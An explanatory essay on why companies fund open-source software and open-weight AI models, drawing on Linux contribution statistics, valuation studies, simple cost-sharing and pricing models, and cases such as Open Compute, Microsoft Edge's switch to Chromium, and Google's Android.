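# Why companies fund open-source software and open-weight AI, and when it pays them

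## Why would a company pay for software that its rivals can use for free?

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, change and share its source code, the text that programmers write. The best-known example is Linux, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that divides a computer's processor, memory and devices among the other programs running on it. Linux runs on Android phones and most of the world's servers, and it is free to use. Yet Intel and AMD, which compete to sell processors, both employ engineers to improve it, and each benefits from the other's work. In recent years, some companies have similarly spent heavily on training AI models and then let anyone download them, including competitors.

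Part of the reason is that a rival's free use adds almost nothing to the company's costs. Economists separate fixed cost, which a producer pays once however much it makes, from marginal cost, the cost of making one more. A bakery's oven is a fixed cost, while the flour in each loaf is a marginal one. Nearly all the cost of software is fixed. Programmers may work for years on the first copy, but each further copy takes only a few seconds of network traffic. Copying also doesn't use up the original, so when AMD runs code that Intel's engineers wrote, Intel's own copy works exactly as before. Free use can still hurt the company by making its rival a stronger competitor, and how much it hurts depends on what the software is for.

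A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has adjusted until the model's output is useful. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download and run, usually without the training data and sometimes under a restrictive licence. Open-source software comes with source code that anyone may alter and use in products they sell. People with open weights can run the model and adapt it, but they usually can't see how it was made or rebuild it from scratch. Companies often call both kinds of release "open source", which obscures this difference.

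### Who writes the code

In 2007, most Linux kernel developers were paid for their work, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux development. LWN found this by matching changes in the code to their authors' employers. The site reported that people still widely said volunteers developed most of the kernel, which began in 1991 as a student's hobby.

LWN has kept counting since then. *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) reports that version 7.0, released in April 2026, contained 14,251 changes by 2,362 developers, and LWN identified 225 employers behind them. The table shows the seven that contributed the most, as well as the developers who have no employer and those whose employer LWN could not identify.

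| Who employs the developer | Share of changes in Linux 7.0 | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 10.8% | Processors |
| Google | 7.5% | Advertising and cloud computing |
| AMD | 6.6% | Processors and graphics chips |
| Red Hat | 6.5% | Subscriptions for supported versions of Linux |
| Qualcomm | 5.6% | Phone chips |
| Meta | 3.0% | Advertising on social networks |
| SUSE | 2.5% | Subscriptions for supported versions of Linux |
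| No employer | 4.2% | |
| Unknown | 11.7% | |

Even if every developer in the "unknown" row works unpaid, volunteers wrote only about 16% of the changes. The share of unpaid work could be slightly higher, since an Intel engineer may also fix something on a weekend, but employees would have to write a great many changes in their spare time to raise it much.

A count of changes is a crude measure, because a corrected typo and a new driver each count as one. Counting lines of code is worse in some ways, because it overstates the work behind graphics drivers such as AMD's, which come with huge files that do little more than list the hardware's settings. AMD leads version 7.0 by that measure with 17.2%, and its graphics driver accounts for much of this. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* that files of this kind and the code that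 came with them made up about a third of all the new material in the first test version of Linux 7.3.

Neither count measures who decides what goes into the kernel. Each area of the kernel has maintainers, who review other people's changes and sign off on the ones they accept. For the previous release, *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) credits Meta's employees with 2.6% of the changes but 11.8% of these sign-offs, more than any other company. So Meta pays for more of Linux than its place in the table suggests, though its share of sign-offs is far too small to give it control.

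AI tools are now making the employer figures less precise. The "unknown" share grew from 9.8% to 11.7% between versions 6.19 and 7.0, which Corbet attributed to an influx of newcomers. Linux 7.3, released in October 2026, set a record with 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, of whom 807 were new. In the networking code alone, the maintainer Jakub Kicinski estimated that a third to a half of the 648 changes queued for the next release looked like low-priority, AI-driven fixes and cleanups, Vaughan-Nichols reported. Kicinski called the maintainers "completely overwhelmed". An outsider with a coding model can now produce a patch with little effort, but someone still has to review it, and company employees do much of the reviewing.

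Linux is unusually large and well funded, so it can't represent all of open source. More broadly, *The Private Value of Open-Source Innovation* (Emery, Lim and Ye, 2024) examined what public companies do on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, and found that firms with open-source projects make up 68% of the US stock market by value. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses many such projects, has roughly 1,500 member companies (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026, *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*). In a survey the foundation ran in November 2025, 72% of organisations said they contribute in some form, although people who answer a Linux Foundation survey are probably keener on open source than most.

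Companies pay for most of the big shared projects, but they also depend on many small ones that people maintain in their spare time. The trade publication The Stack has written about a JavaScript library that turns up "everywhere" while its maintainer is broke.

### What the shared code is worth

The most quoted attempt to value open-source software is *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, economists then at Harvard Business School and the University of Toronto. The Linux Foundation sponsored it. The paper estimates that rewriting the widely used open-source packages once, from scratch, would cost about $4.15 billion. If every firm that uses a package had to write its own version, the total cost would be about $8.8 trillion, roughly two thousand times as much. Whitacre (2024) quotes Nagle's summary of both figures in *Questioning “The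 Value of Open Source Software”*.

Free software has no price to look up, so the economists used the wages of the programmers it would take to replace it. They estimated the labour with COCOMO II, a standard formula that turns the size of a program into working time. An older and simpler version of the formula shows how this goes. *Measuring Woody*, a 2005 study of the Debian 3.0 operating system, used

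months of work = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

This gives about 302 months, or 25 years of one programmer's time, for a program of 100,000 lines. The exponent is slightly above one, so a big program takes a little more work per line than a small one. The study assumed a salary of $56,286 and multiplied it by 2.4 for overheads, so the 100,000-line program would cost about $3.4 million. The same method, applied package by package to Debian's 105 million lines, gave $3.6 billion.

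That is not far below the 2024 figure for all widely used open source, which is a reason for caution about both numbers. The estimates depend heavily on which packages are counted and what the hypothetical programmers are assumed to earn.

To get from the first figure to the second, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou needed to know how many firms use each package. According to the Open Logistics Foundation, an industry body that promotes shared software, they combined Census II, a survey of the open-source components inside the software that companies sell, with BuiltWith, a dataset of the technology behind companies' websites. They then multiplied the cost of rewriting each package by the number of firms using it and added up the results. If a thousand firms use the 100,000-line program above, it adds $3.4 million to the first figure and $3.4 billion to the second. Dividing $8.8 trillion by $4.15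 billion suggests that each dollar's worth of code serves around 2,100 firms on average.

The larger figure is also the basis for a claim, repeated by The Stack and others, that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. Firms currently spend about $3.4 trillion, and adding $8.8 trillion makes $12.2 trillion.

The $8.8 trillion figure measures duplicated work on the assumption that firms can't trade or share software. It is not a market price, and it surely overstates what firms would lose. If two thousand firms needed the same library, the first to finish writing it could sell copies to the rest for a small fraction of what it cost to write, and some firms would decide to manage without it. The estimate also has a wide range, which Wladawsky-Berger gives as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. Because the method prices all the work in wages, the total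 rises and falls in proportion to the wage assumed.

A method based on lines of code also errs in the other direction. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) points out that it ignores maintenance and all the non-technical labour around a project. The Linux maintainers' work on their backlog of patches would count for very little. Whitacre, then at the software company Sentry, thought the paper "fundamentally flawed", though helpful in parts. The smaller figure seems the safer of the two, if taken only as a rough cost of writing the code.

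The $8.8 trillion goes to users, so it doesn't explain why a company would fund a project. That decision depends on what the project brings back to the company that paid for it. Emery and colleagues put this value at nearly $25 billion for all the projects in their sample, or $842,000 for the average one. They also found that projects under fully permissive licences, which place almost no conditions on users, are generally worth less to their owners. Free use by rivals may reduce a project's value to its owner, or companies may choose the most permissive licences for the code that matters least to them.

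### The cost-centre argument

A restaurant's dishwashing is a cost centre, which is an activity a company pays for because it needs the result, not because it sells it. Dinners are the restaurant's profit centre. It sells them, so it would lose revenue by giving them away. Customers don't choose a restaurant for its dishwashing, so if all the restaurants on a street shared one dishwashing service, each could pay less without losing customers to the others.

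The restaurant also depends on things it doesn't produce, such as the gas supply, the ovens and the booking system. In computing, the technologies that a product is built on are called its stack, and each one is a layer. An AI product's stack might run from chips, through an operating system and a model, up to the application that people see. A firm has a stack advantage when it controls a layer that its rivals must use. If one restaurant owned the street's only gas main, for example, it could overcharge the others or cut off their supply.

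According to the cost-centre argument, a company benefits from funding open software, and perhaps open AI models, when it needs them but does not sell them. First, sharing saves money because many users split a fixed cost that each would otherwise bear alone or pay to a vendor with a margin on top. Second, sharing stops rivals from gaining an advantage by controlling a layer of the software stack, because no company can charge for access to a layer whose code everyone else may copy and change.

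Saving money and avoiding dependence on a competitor are separate reasons to fund open software. A hospital and a bank don't compete, but they can still save money by sharing database software. A firm might also pay more for an open layer than for a closed one to avoid depending on a competitor. *What to share, when, and where* (2022), a set of case studies based on interviews, includes an example close to the second reason. One company thought a supplier was charging too much for infrastructure software, so it built a replacement and released the code. An employee described the release as "a competitive advantage in the negotiations" with that supplier. The supplier wasn't a competitor, and this is one company's account of its own motives, but the reasoning is the same.

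Of the companies in the Linux table, Google and Meta fit the argument best. They run their data centres on Linux, and people don't choose a search engine or a social network for its kernel. Intel, AMD and Qualcomm sell chips, which are useless without an operating system. Linux is a complement to those chips, meaning a product that people buy or use together with another, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as cheap parking does for restaurants. Red Hat and SUSE fit less well because they sell subscriptions for Linux itself, which puts it much closer to their profit centre.

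A company could use the shared software and leave others to pay for it, which economists call free riding. In the Linux Foundation's survey, respondents put the benefits of using open source at 4.8 times the cost and the benefits of contributing at 2.5 times, Wladawsky-Berger reports. These are the respondents' own estimates, and Intel and Toyota helped to sponsor the survey. If the estimates are right, contributing pays, but not as well as just using the software, so companies have a reason to free ride.

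Contributing also helps companies recruit, because good engineers like to work on code their peers can see. The survey's report lists attracting and keeping talent among the returns. A well-regarded project also improves a firm's reputation, and some of the people involved just want to give something back. But these reasons apply to almost any software a company might release, so they do little to explain why companies open some of their code and keep the rest secret. Google's employees, for example, wrote 1,075 of the changes in Linux 7.0, but the company keeps its search ranking code secret.

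## How can sharing software cost less than building or buying it?

A company that needs software can write it, buy it, or share the work with other companies that need the same thing. The programmer Eric Raymond compared these options in *The Magic Cauldron* (1999) by separating a program's use value, its worth to someone who runs it, from its sale value, what it would earn as a product. He argued in the chapter *Use-Value Funding Models* that releasing the source code threatens only the sale value, because the owner's copy still works as before.

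Raymond's main example was Apache, an open-source web server, the program that sends a site's pages to its visitors. A firm with a busy website could buy a closed server, but it would then depend on the vendor's plans and could change the program only in ways the vendor had provided for. It could write its own server and get exactly the features it wanted, but it would bear the whole cost of development and might have no one to maintain the program after its author left. Or it could join the webmasters who were pooling their work on Apache. It could still change any part of the program, and many other people would be looking for bugs.

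By November 2000, Apache and programs derived from it had 60% of the market. That is weak evidence that sharing the work saved money, because Apache was free and most of the sites that ran it probably contributed nothing. Raymond, however, took the market share as a sign of how strong the advantage was.

Raymond's other case is about risk. Two programmers at Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wrote a system that sent print jobs around the company and rerouted them when a printer ran out of paper or toner. Ben Woodard of Cisco writes in *Building An Enterprise Printing System* that the company had more than 2,000 printers and wanted a very small staff to look after them. The two programmers realised that they would both leave one day, and that the software would then slowly stop working as everything around it changed. They urged their manager to release the code so that people at other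 companies would learn it and help maintain it. Cisco didn't sell print software, so it had no sales to lose. Its reason for sharing was closer to insurance against losing the programmers than to saving money, and that insurance works only if outsiders take up the code.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm needs a certain system for five years. Writing and maintaining it alone would cost $20 million, and a licence from a vendor would cost $25 million. A version that several firms could share would cost $30 million in total. That is more than a system for one firm, because the shared version has to suit all of them and they have to agree on changes. Each firm would also spend $2 million on integration, which means fitting the shared version to its other systems. If n firms split the work evenly, then

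cost per firm = $30 million ÷ n + $2 million

| Firms sharing | Cost per firm | Saving compared with building alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32 million | −$12 million |
| 2 | $17 million | $3 million |
| 3 | $12 million | $8 million |
| 4 | $9.5 million | $10.5 million |
| 5 | $8 million | $12 million |
| 10 | $5 million | $15 million |

A firm that develops a shareable system and finds no partners is worse off than if it had bought a system or built one just for itself. Sharing costs less than building as soon as a second firm joins. Five firms together spend $40 million instead of the $100 million that five separate systems would cost, so each saves $12 million. Savings grow more slowly as more firms join, and going from five firms to ten saves each one only another $3 million.

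A licence can cost more than building the software, even though a vendor can spread its costs over many customers, because the vendor has to find those customers and wants a profit. Bruce Perens (2005), in *The Emerging Economic Paradigm of Open Source*, estimated that less than a tenth of what people paid for boxed software in shops went towards developing, documenting and marketing it. For software that firms wrote in-house, Perens put the share that went into development at 50% to 80%. These are rough estimates from a time when software still came in boxes. Perens also accepted that a vendor with a mass market can charge each customer very little, even if its selling is wasteful. Sharing is therefore most likely to cost less than buying when the vendor has few customers, or when its customers can't switch to another vendor.

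A firm also has to weigh the saving against the extra profit it would earn by keeping the software to itself. In the five-firm case, it should build alone if exclusive use would add more than $12 million in profit over the five years. If it can find only one partner, the saving falls to $3 million, and so does the extra profit needed to justify building alone.

### Which software gives a firm an advantage?

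Raymond's claim that sharing software leaves its use value intact fails for software that wins customers. Perens, who founded the Open Source Initiative with Raymond in 1998, called such software differentiating because it makes customers choose one firm over another. His example was Amazon's feature for suggesting books to customers. Barnes & Noble didn't have it at the time, and Amazon would have been foolish to share it.

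Perens suggested two questions for telling whether software differentiates a firm. The first is whether a competitor can get the same software. If it can, as with Windows or Linux, the software can't set the firm apart for long. The second is whether customers can see the software's effects. Customers don't care which operating system a shop uses unless it keeps crashing. Perens guessed that perhaps 90% of the software in any business doesn't differentiate it, including operating systems, databases and web servers. He argued that a direct competitor may be the best partner for sharing such software, because its needs are the most similar.

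Both checks can mislead. Competitors can't get a firm's in-house software until the firm releases it, so the first check would make all of it look special. It seems more useful to ask whether a competitor could soon build or buy something as good. The second check misses software that lowers costs. Customers of an online grocer never see the program that plans its delivery routes, but if the program saves enough fuel and time, the grocer can charge less than its competitors. In the example, that program would be worth keeping private if the advantage came to $15 million over five years, and worth sharing if it came to $5 million. Managers would have to estimate this figure and may well overrate their own code. Perens warned of companies that refuse outside work because they can't believe it is as good as theirs.

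### Why contribute when others will pay?

In the example, a firm could pay only the $2 million for integration and let the other four write the shared version. This works well until the firm wants to change the code. Developers call the shared main version of an open project "upstream", and users can send their changes there. If the firm adds a feature to its own copy and keeps it private, its engineers have to fit the feature into each new upstream version and test it again, and they may have to rewrite it if the code around it has changed a lot. If the firm instead sends the feature upstream and the maintainers accept it, anyone who later changes that part of the code normally has to keep the feature working.

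If this rework costs $1.5 million a year, free riding costs $9.5 million over five years, with $7.5 million going to rework and $2 million to integration. Contributing costs $8 million, so it is cheaper even though the company could use the code without contributing.

That result depends on how many others contribute. With four contributors, each pays $9.5 million, the same as a free rider. With three, each pays $12 million and would save money by free riding if the other two kept contributing. A project that loses a couple of its five backers could therefore lose the rest. With ten contributors, each pays $5 million and has little reason to leave. A firm that runs the software unchanged has no rework to avoid, so it pays $2 million without contributing, and contributing would add to its costs.

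*ROI for Open Source Software Contribution* (Boysel and Lawson, 2026) reports evidence on these costs from the Linux Foundation's survey, which drew 567 usable responses. Of the respondents, 68% said their organisations run some open-source software unmodified, 49% said they send changes upstream, and 45% said they keep forks, which are separately maintained copies of a project. The 238 respondents who gave details reported 86 forks per organisation on average, with 60 hours of work on each fork every release cycle. That makes 5,160 hours per organisation each cycle, which Boysel and Lawson value at $258,000, assuming a wage of $50 an hour.

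This is weaker evidence for contributing than it seems. Sixty hours at $50 an hour is only $3,000 per fork, so a private copy of a typical component is cheap to keep. The $1.5 million a year in the example would fit a large system that the firm has altered heavily. Costs rise with the size of the organisation, and those with more than 5,000 employees reported 136 forks and about 11,150 hours per release cycle. Respondents also put the cost of working around missing features at $670,000 a year for the average organisation. Contributing could remove some of this cost, but maintainers won't accept every feature that one company wants.

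The survey also asked people to compare the benefits of contributing with the costs:

| Activity | Reported benefits divided by costs |
|---|---|
| Using open source | 4.8 |
| Contributing code | 3.6 |
| Contributing other work, such as documentation or user support | 3.2 |
| Giving money | 2.4 |
| Belonging to an open-source foundation | 4.8 |

The benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.5 that Wladawsky-Berger gave for contributing, in his account of the survey, is therefore too low for code. Boysel and Lawson give a range of two to five, depending on the type of contribution. Using open source has a higher ratio than contributing code, but a firm can do both, so the comparison matters less than whether contributing returns more than it costs.

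The ratios are self-reported, and each one for contributing is based on 118 to 165 answers. The Linux Foundation recruited many respondents from its own subscribers and members, though it added others from a commercial panel. It also sells memberships, the form of contribution with the highest reported return. Employees of Intel and Toyota wrote forewords praising contribution.

Boysel and Lawson add an economic model of the 100 organisations that contribute most to projects affiliated with the foundation. They estimate that these organisations spent $3.9 billion between 2018 and 2025 and gained $23.2 billion. But the model can't test whether contributing pays, because it assumes that organisations contribute only when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs. Boysel and Lawson also took the model's plausible range of returns from the survey, so the close match between the two doesn't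 confirm either.

In *Learning by Contributing* (2018), Frank Nagle, one of the economists behind the $8.8 trillion estimate, compared the productivity of US companies that contributed code to Linux with that of similar companies that didn't. He combined records of Linux contributions with data on the technology the companies used between 2000 and 2009, and followed the companies over time. The contributors got up to 100% more productive value from the open-source software they used. Nagle's explanation is that their engineers learned from more experienced developers, who commented on their work.

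The 100% figure is the top of a range, and it applies only to the gain from using open source, which was moderate to begin with, not to a company's whole output. *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods*, Nagle's summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, mentions a related study of more than 1,500 companies. Those that produced or relied heavily on information technology became more productive when they used more open source, while the others saw no improvement in the year they adopted it. The matching in the contribution study can't rule out that contributors had better engineers, and its data are old and cover contributions to only one project. It is still better evidence than the survey, because companies didn't have to estimate their own benefits.

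Nagle also found that the gains came mainly from writing code rather than approving others' code. Meta's employees approve a larger share of Linux code than they write, so learning does little to explain the company's spending on Linux. Meta seems more likely to benefit from some influence over what goes into the kernel.

### Sharing the cost of escaping a supplier

Companies that buy the same component from a single supplier have another reason to work together, because the supplier can charge them well above its costs. *Open Sourcing as a Profit-Maximizing Strategy for Downstream Firms* (Gambardella and von Hippel, 2019) models competing downstream firms, which buy a component from a monopoly supplier and use it in what they sell. Each firm can keep buying from the supplier, design a substitute alone or within a closed group, or help design one that anyone may use. A contractor then makes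 the open design and charges only its average cost of production.

Gambardella and von Hippel were thinking mainly of hardware, where each unit gets cheaper as a factory makes more of them. In their model, if Q is the quantity made, the average cost is proportional to

Q^(−α/(1+α))

where α measures how strongly costs fall with scale. If α is 0.5, the exponent is −1/3, so doubling the quantity cuts the average cost by about 21%, and halving it raises the average cost by about 26%. Every firm that moves to the open design therefore makes that design cheaper and the supplier's product more expensive to make, which gives the next firm more reason to move. Gambardella and von Hippel call this "scale stealing".

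Free riders who buy open hardware help lower its manufacturing cost, so the firms that paid for the design can gain from letting others use it. Software doesn't offer this benefit because copies cost almost nothing to make. Gambardella and von Hippel therefore expect firms to find openness profitable more often in hardware than in software.

Their result also depends on contributors gaining more from the design than free riders do, for instance because they can shape it to their own needs. Otherwise too many firms would free ride, leaving too few to pay for the design. The model assumes this advantage, and Nagle's study is one reason to believe it exists. The model also assumes a monopoly supplier, and buyers who can already choose among several suppliers have less to gain from sharing a design.

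If the firms instead shared the design only within a group of paying members, they would have to spend money keeping others out and would lose potential contributors. Perens thought closed groups had a terrible record with software. He pointed to Taligent and Monterey, two industry consortia that set out to replace the Unix operating system, and noted that Linux replaced it instead. The agricultural company Cargill founded a group that shared code only among its members, then left it two years later.

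Gambardella and von Hippel give the example of the Open Compute Project, which Facebook, now Meta, launched in 2011 to publish designs for its servers and data centres. At the launch, Facebook (2011) announced that its new data centre in Prineville used 38% less energy for the same work than its existing ones and cost 24% less to build. In January 2014, Mark Zuckerberg put the savings at more than $1.2 billion over three years, according to The Next Web's *Facebook says Open Compute Project helped it save $1.2B in infrastructure costs* (2014). The following year, Facebook's *Open Compute Project Summit* (2015) put them at nearly $2 billion over three years.

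It is hard to say how much of this came from sharing. The 2011 figures date from the launch, so they mostly reflect replacing standard equipment with a custom design. The later totals also include "related efficiency work". Jay Parikh, then Facebook's vice president of engineering, attributed the $2 billion to improvements in its data centres, software and network, as CIO reported in *Facebook nets billions in savings from Open Compute Project*. Facebook also had a reason to advertise large savings, because it wanted other companies to adopt its designs.

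By 2015, Facebook had released the designs for every major physical component of its data centres, and nearly 200 companies were taking part. Their orders may well have lowered the prices Facebook paid, as the model predicts. The published savings don't measure this effect, because they aren't based on a comparison with what Facebook would have paid for the same hardware if it had kept the designs private.

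### When Microsoft stopped building its own browser engine

Microsoft's change of browser engine gave researchers a clearer view of a company moving from building software to sharing it, because the change had a known date and few people expected it. A browser's engine turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen. Microsoft wrote its own engine for its Edge browser until December 2018, when it announced a move to Chromium, the open-source project that Google leads and uses for Chrome. The new Edge came out in January 2020.

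*Open at the Core* (Haese and Peukert, 2025) uses a method called difference-in-differences to compare the changes in Edge with those in browsers that don't use Chromium, such as Firefox and Safari. If every browser was speeding up its releases anyway, for example, the comparison subtracts that general trend and leaves the change specific to Edge. This works only if Edge would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others, and their trends before the switch suggest that it would have.

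The time between Edge's releases fell from 203 days to 53, and Edge caught up with Chrome in the number of web features it supported. Its market share rose by 4 percentage points in a sample of 35 industrial countries. The gain came from smaller Chromium browsers and from people leaving Microsoft's old Internet Explorer, while Chrome kept its share.

Microsoft's engineers had written almost nothing for Chromium before 2018, but they became regular contributors, so Microsoft didn't free ride. Contributions from developers outside Microsoft and Google rose by 6%, so there is no sign that Microsoft's arrival drove others away.

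The switch also had drawbacks. Edge loaded pages more slowly, at least in Haese and Peukert's tests on Wikipedia and Craigslist, two sites simple enough for old browsers to display. Microsoft gave up most of the web features its engineers had developed for the old engine, and Edge became more like its competitors. By Perens's standard, this was probably a small loss, because the old engine had attracted few users and web developers had little reason to support it.

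Haese and Peukert measured quality and market share, not money, so their study can't show how much Microsoft saved. Some of the gain in market share may have come from wider distribution. The old Edge ran only on Windows 10, but Microsoft released the new one for other systems, including macOS.

Microsoft now relies on a project that a competitor leads, the kind of dependence that sharing is supposed to prevent. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, warned at the time that the switch would give Google more power. Chromium's licence lets Microsoft take the code and develop it separately, which limits what Google can demand. But Microsoft would then have to pay for most of the work on an engine, as it did before the switch.

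## How does giving software away weaken a rival?

A company may pay for open software to save money, but also because it changes what other companies can charge. Joel Spolsky, a programmer who had worked at Microsoft, explained how in his 2002 blog essay *Strategy Letter V*. He saw large public companies paying teams of programmers to write open-source software, and he believed they were doing it for profit.

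Spolsky's explanation is that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". A product's complements are the things people buy along with it. Flights to Miami are a complement to hotel rooms there, so Miami hotels want those flights to be as cheap as possible. To commoditise a product is to get many suppliers selling interchangeable versions of it, so that competition pushes the price down towards the cost of supply.

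Two of his examples come from the early personal computer. IBM built its PC from standard parts and published the details of how they connected, so dozens of firms began to make memory cards, disk drives and printers for it. This commoditised the add-ons, and their low prices helped IBM sell more PCs. Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM but kept the right to sell it to others, which commoditised the PC itself. Other manufacturers copied the PC and competition cut its price, but most of the machines needed Microsoft's software.

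The pseudonymous essayist Gwern has collected many more cases in *Laws of Tech*, from credit cards to genome sequencing. In each one, companies try to dominate one layer of a stack while encouraging competition in the others. Gwern chose the cases because they seemed to fit, so the list can't show how often companies try this and fail. Gwern also mostly inferred the companies' motives from their actions.

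A company that opens a complement to its own product can attract more customers, because the complement becomes cheaper. It can also stop a rival from raising the complement's price or changing its terms, and deprive the rival of revenue it could have spent on competing. The rival may sell a different kind of product. Airlines and hotels, for example, both want a larger share of what a tourist will pay for a trip.

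### What a cheaper complement is worth

A simple model gives the size of the first gain. Suppose that customers always buy two layers together, one from the firm at price p1 and one from its rival at price p2. The number of bundles they buy is

quantity = a − p1 − p2

where a is the number they would take if both layers were free. The firm's layer costs nothing to supply, and each copy of the rival's layer costs c.

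If each company is the only supplier of its layer, each sets the price that earns it the most, given the other's price. The firm's profit is p1 × (a − p1 − p2), which is highest when p1 = (a − p2)/2. The rival's profit is (p2 − c) × (a − p1 − p2), which is highest when p2 = (a + c − p1)/2. Both conditions hold when p1 = (a − c)/3 and p2 = (a + 2c)/3. Customers then buy (a − c)/3 bundles, and the firm earns

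(a − c)²/9

The rival earns the same amount. Now suppose that the firm funds an open version of the rival's layer, and competition brings p2 down to c. The firm's best price becomes (a − c)/2, customers buy (a − c)/2 bundles, and the firm earns

(a − c)²/4

The table shows both cases with a = 120 and c = 0.

| | Rival controls its layer | Layer is open |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's price | 40 | 60 |
| Price of the other layer | 40 | 0 |
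| Price of the bundle | 80 | 60 |
| Bundles sold | 40 | 60 |
| Firm's profit | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Rival's profit | 1,600 | 0 |

The firm gains 2,000 per period, more than the 1,600 the rival loses, so it could profitably spend anything less than 2,000 per period to fund the open version. When two monopolists price separately, each ignores how its high price reduces the other's sales, so the bundle's price is above the level that would maximize their combined profit. Customers also gain, because the bundle's price falls from 80 to 60 even though the firm raises its own price by half.

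The gain shrinks if the rival's layer is costly to supply, because opening that layer can remove the rival's margin, but someone still has to pay the cost of each copy. With c = 30, the firm's profit rises from 900 to 2,025, a gain of only 1,125.

If suppliers already compete to provide the layer, its price is already c, and the gain is zero. Spolsky reports a similar case with Microsoft's first Xbox. Microsoft built the console from standard PC parts, hoping they would keep getting cheaper, but competition had already pushed their prices down, and the prices fell more slowly than Microsoft had planned.

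The model also assumes that customers can switch to the open version without any trouble. The computer maker Sun Microsystems gave away an office suite, StarOffice, but Microsoft Office users still had to learn new habits and convert old files. Spolsky kept using Internet Explorer partly because he was used to one of its keyboard shortcuts. If each customer in the example with c = 0 would pay 15 to avoid switching, the rival can keep charging 15. The firm then earns about 2,756, and its gain falls from 2,000 to 1,156.

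### Stopping a rival from taking control

A company may want to open a layer that is already free. When Netscape released the source code of its web browser in 1998, Microsoft was already giving Internet Explorer away, so the release could not lower the price of browsers. Spolsky thought Netscape was trying to prevent Microsoft from gaining a browser monopoly, which could have let it charge for browsers indirectly, for example by raising the price of Windows. He called this argument shaky, though, and suspected that Netscape's managers may simply have gone along with what their programmers wanted.

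The same model gives a rough value for this kind of protection. Suppose the other layer is competitive today and the firm earns a profit of 3,600 per period, but it sees a one-in-five chance that a rival will take over the layer and cut the firm's profit to 1,600. The expected loss is 400 per period, so the firm could sensibly pay up to that amount to keep the layer open, even though its spending would not change current prices.

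The evidence of intent is better for the X Window System, which draws windows on the screens of Unix computers. The computer maker DEC funded it in the 1980s, when Sun was promoting its own graphics system. Eric Raymond reports at second hand, in a passage that *Laws of Tech* reproduces, that DEC's explicit goal was to "reset the competition". DEC's strategists feared that Sun would control the market if every manufacturer depended on its graphics. An open standard that all of them could use shifted competition back towards hardware, where DEC was strong.

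A company can also use an open layer as a threat. Valve, which owns the PC games shop Steam, has funded work to make games run on Linux. *Laws of Tech* quotes someone who worked on this and wanted game companies to have a backup in case Microsoft tried to squeeze Steam out of Windows. The same passage describes Linux as "a stick to beat Microsoft with". The threat can work even if most players stay on Windows, as long as Microsoft believes they could leave.

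### Taking away a rival's income

Microsoft had used a free product against Netscape first. Netscape's browser was free for personal use, but companies had to pay for it. *Laws of Tech* also quotes the Netscape co-founder Jon Mittelhauser, who said these licences brought in a fair amount of money until Microsoft gave Internet Explorer to everyone, including businesses. Internet Explorer wasn't open source, but giving it away was enough to undercut Netscape.

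A rival's loss of income doesn't by itself raise the funder's profit. In the table, the firm earns 3,600 from the open layer whether or not its rival has income from other products. The loss helps the firm only if the rival would have spent the money attacking the firm's main business. Microsoft had reason to worry about such an attack, because programs that ran in a browser would work on any operating system and make Windows matter less. *Laws of Tech* argues more generally that if a layer has many small suppliers with thin margins, none of them can afford the research that might threaten the company that dominates the next layer.

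Suppliers that are short of money can be a problem for the dominant company too. According to the same account, Apple has had to lend money to its hardware suppliers so that they could develop the materials and manufacturing methods it wanted.

Giving software away to weaken a rival can also bring legal risk. The US government and a group of states sued Microsoft over its treatment of Netscape. Harry First, who led antitrust work for New York's attorney general, later said the objection was that Internet Explorer would end up as the only browser and no rival to Windows could then emerge, not that the browser was free. Open code makes it harder to exclude competitors in this way, because they can use the code too.

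### Google's free layers around search

Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, applied this reasoning to Google in *The Freight Train That Is Android* (2011), on his blog Above the Crowd. Google earns its money from ads next to search results. People reach Google through browsers and phones, and whoever controls those can send them to another search engine. Google was paying Firefox for searches made in the browser's search box, and rumours regularly circulated that Firefox would switch to Microsoft's Bing. Verizon, an American phone network, had already made Bing the default on its BlackBerry phones.

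Gurley compared search to a castle, and Android and Chrome to expensive moats that Google built around it. He argued that Google didn't need a profit from either, because their purpose was to stop other companies from getting between Google and its users. He called Android "less than free", since Google gave phone makers and networks most of the revenue from its app store. A company selling a competing phone system would have to persuade them to pay for it while Google was paying them to use Android.

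Some readers disputed the word "defensive". Techdirt's *Android, Economic Moats* (2011) argued that software with no cost per copy works for attack as well as defence. One commenter on Gurley's post pointed out that cheap smartphones increase the total number of searches, which is the demand effect in the table. Another thought Google was targeting Microsoft's and Apple's most profitable products. The three readings are compatible, and each is probably partly right.

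Gurley was an outsider inferring Google's purpose from its behaviour. His best evidence was a memo by Jonathan Rosenberg, then a senior Google executive, which praised open systems but made an exception for search and advertising. Rosenberg's reason was that opening that code would hurt users. The memo shows that Google kept its profit centre closed, but not that Google built Android to protect that business.

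Google also relied on more than open code to protect search on phones. Phone makers could use Android for free, but those who wanted Google's app store had to install its search app and Chrome too. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, acknowledges this in *The antitrust case*, where he defends the company against the European Commission. He stresses that phone makers could still add another search engine and make it the default. Even so, Google could impose the requirement because it controlled the app store, a layer it hadn't opened.

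### IBM, Linux and Eclipse

In late 2000, IBM announced it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001. Spolsky attributed this to IBM's move into consulting. A business buying a new computer system pays for both the software and the people who install and adapt it, so free software leaves more of the budget for consultants. Linux also gave IBM's customers an alternative to Microsoft's Windows and to Sun's version of Unix.

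This explanation fits IBM's business, but Spolsky cited no statement from IBM to support it. IBM also gave up some sales of its own version of Unix, because some customers would choose Linux instead.

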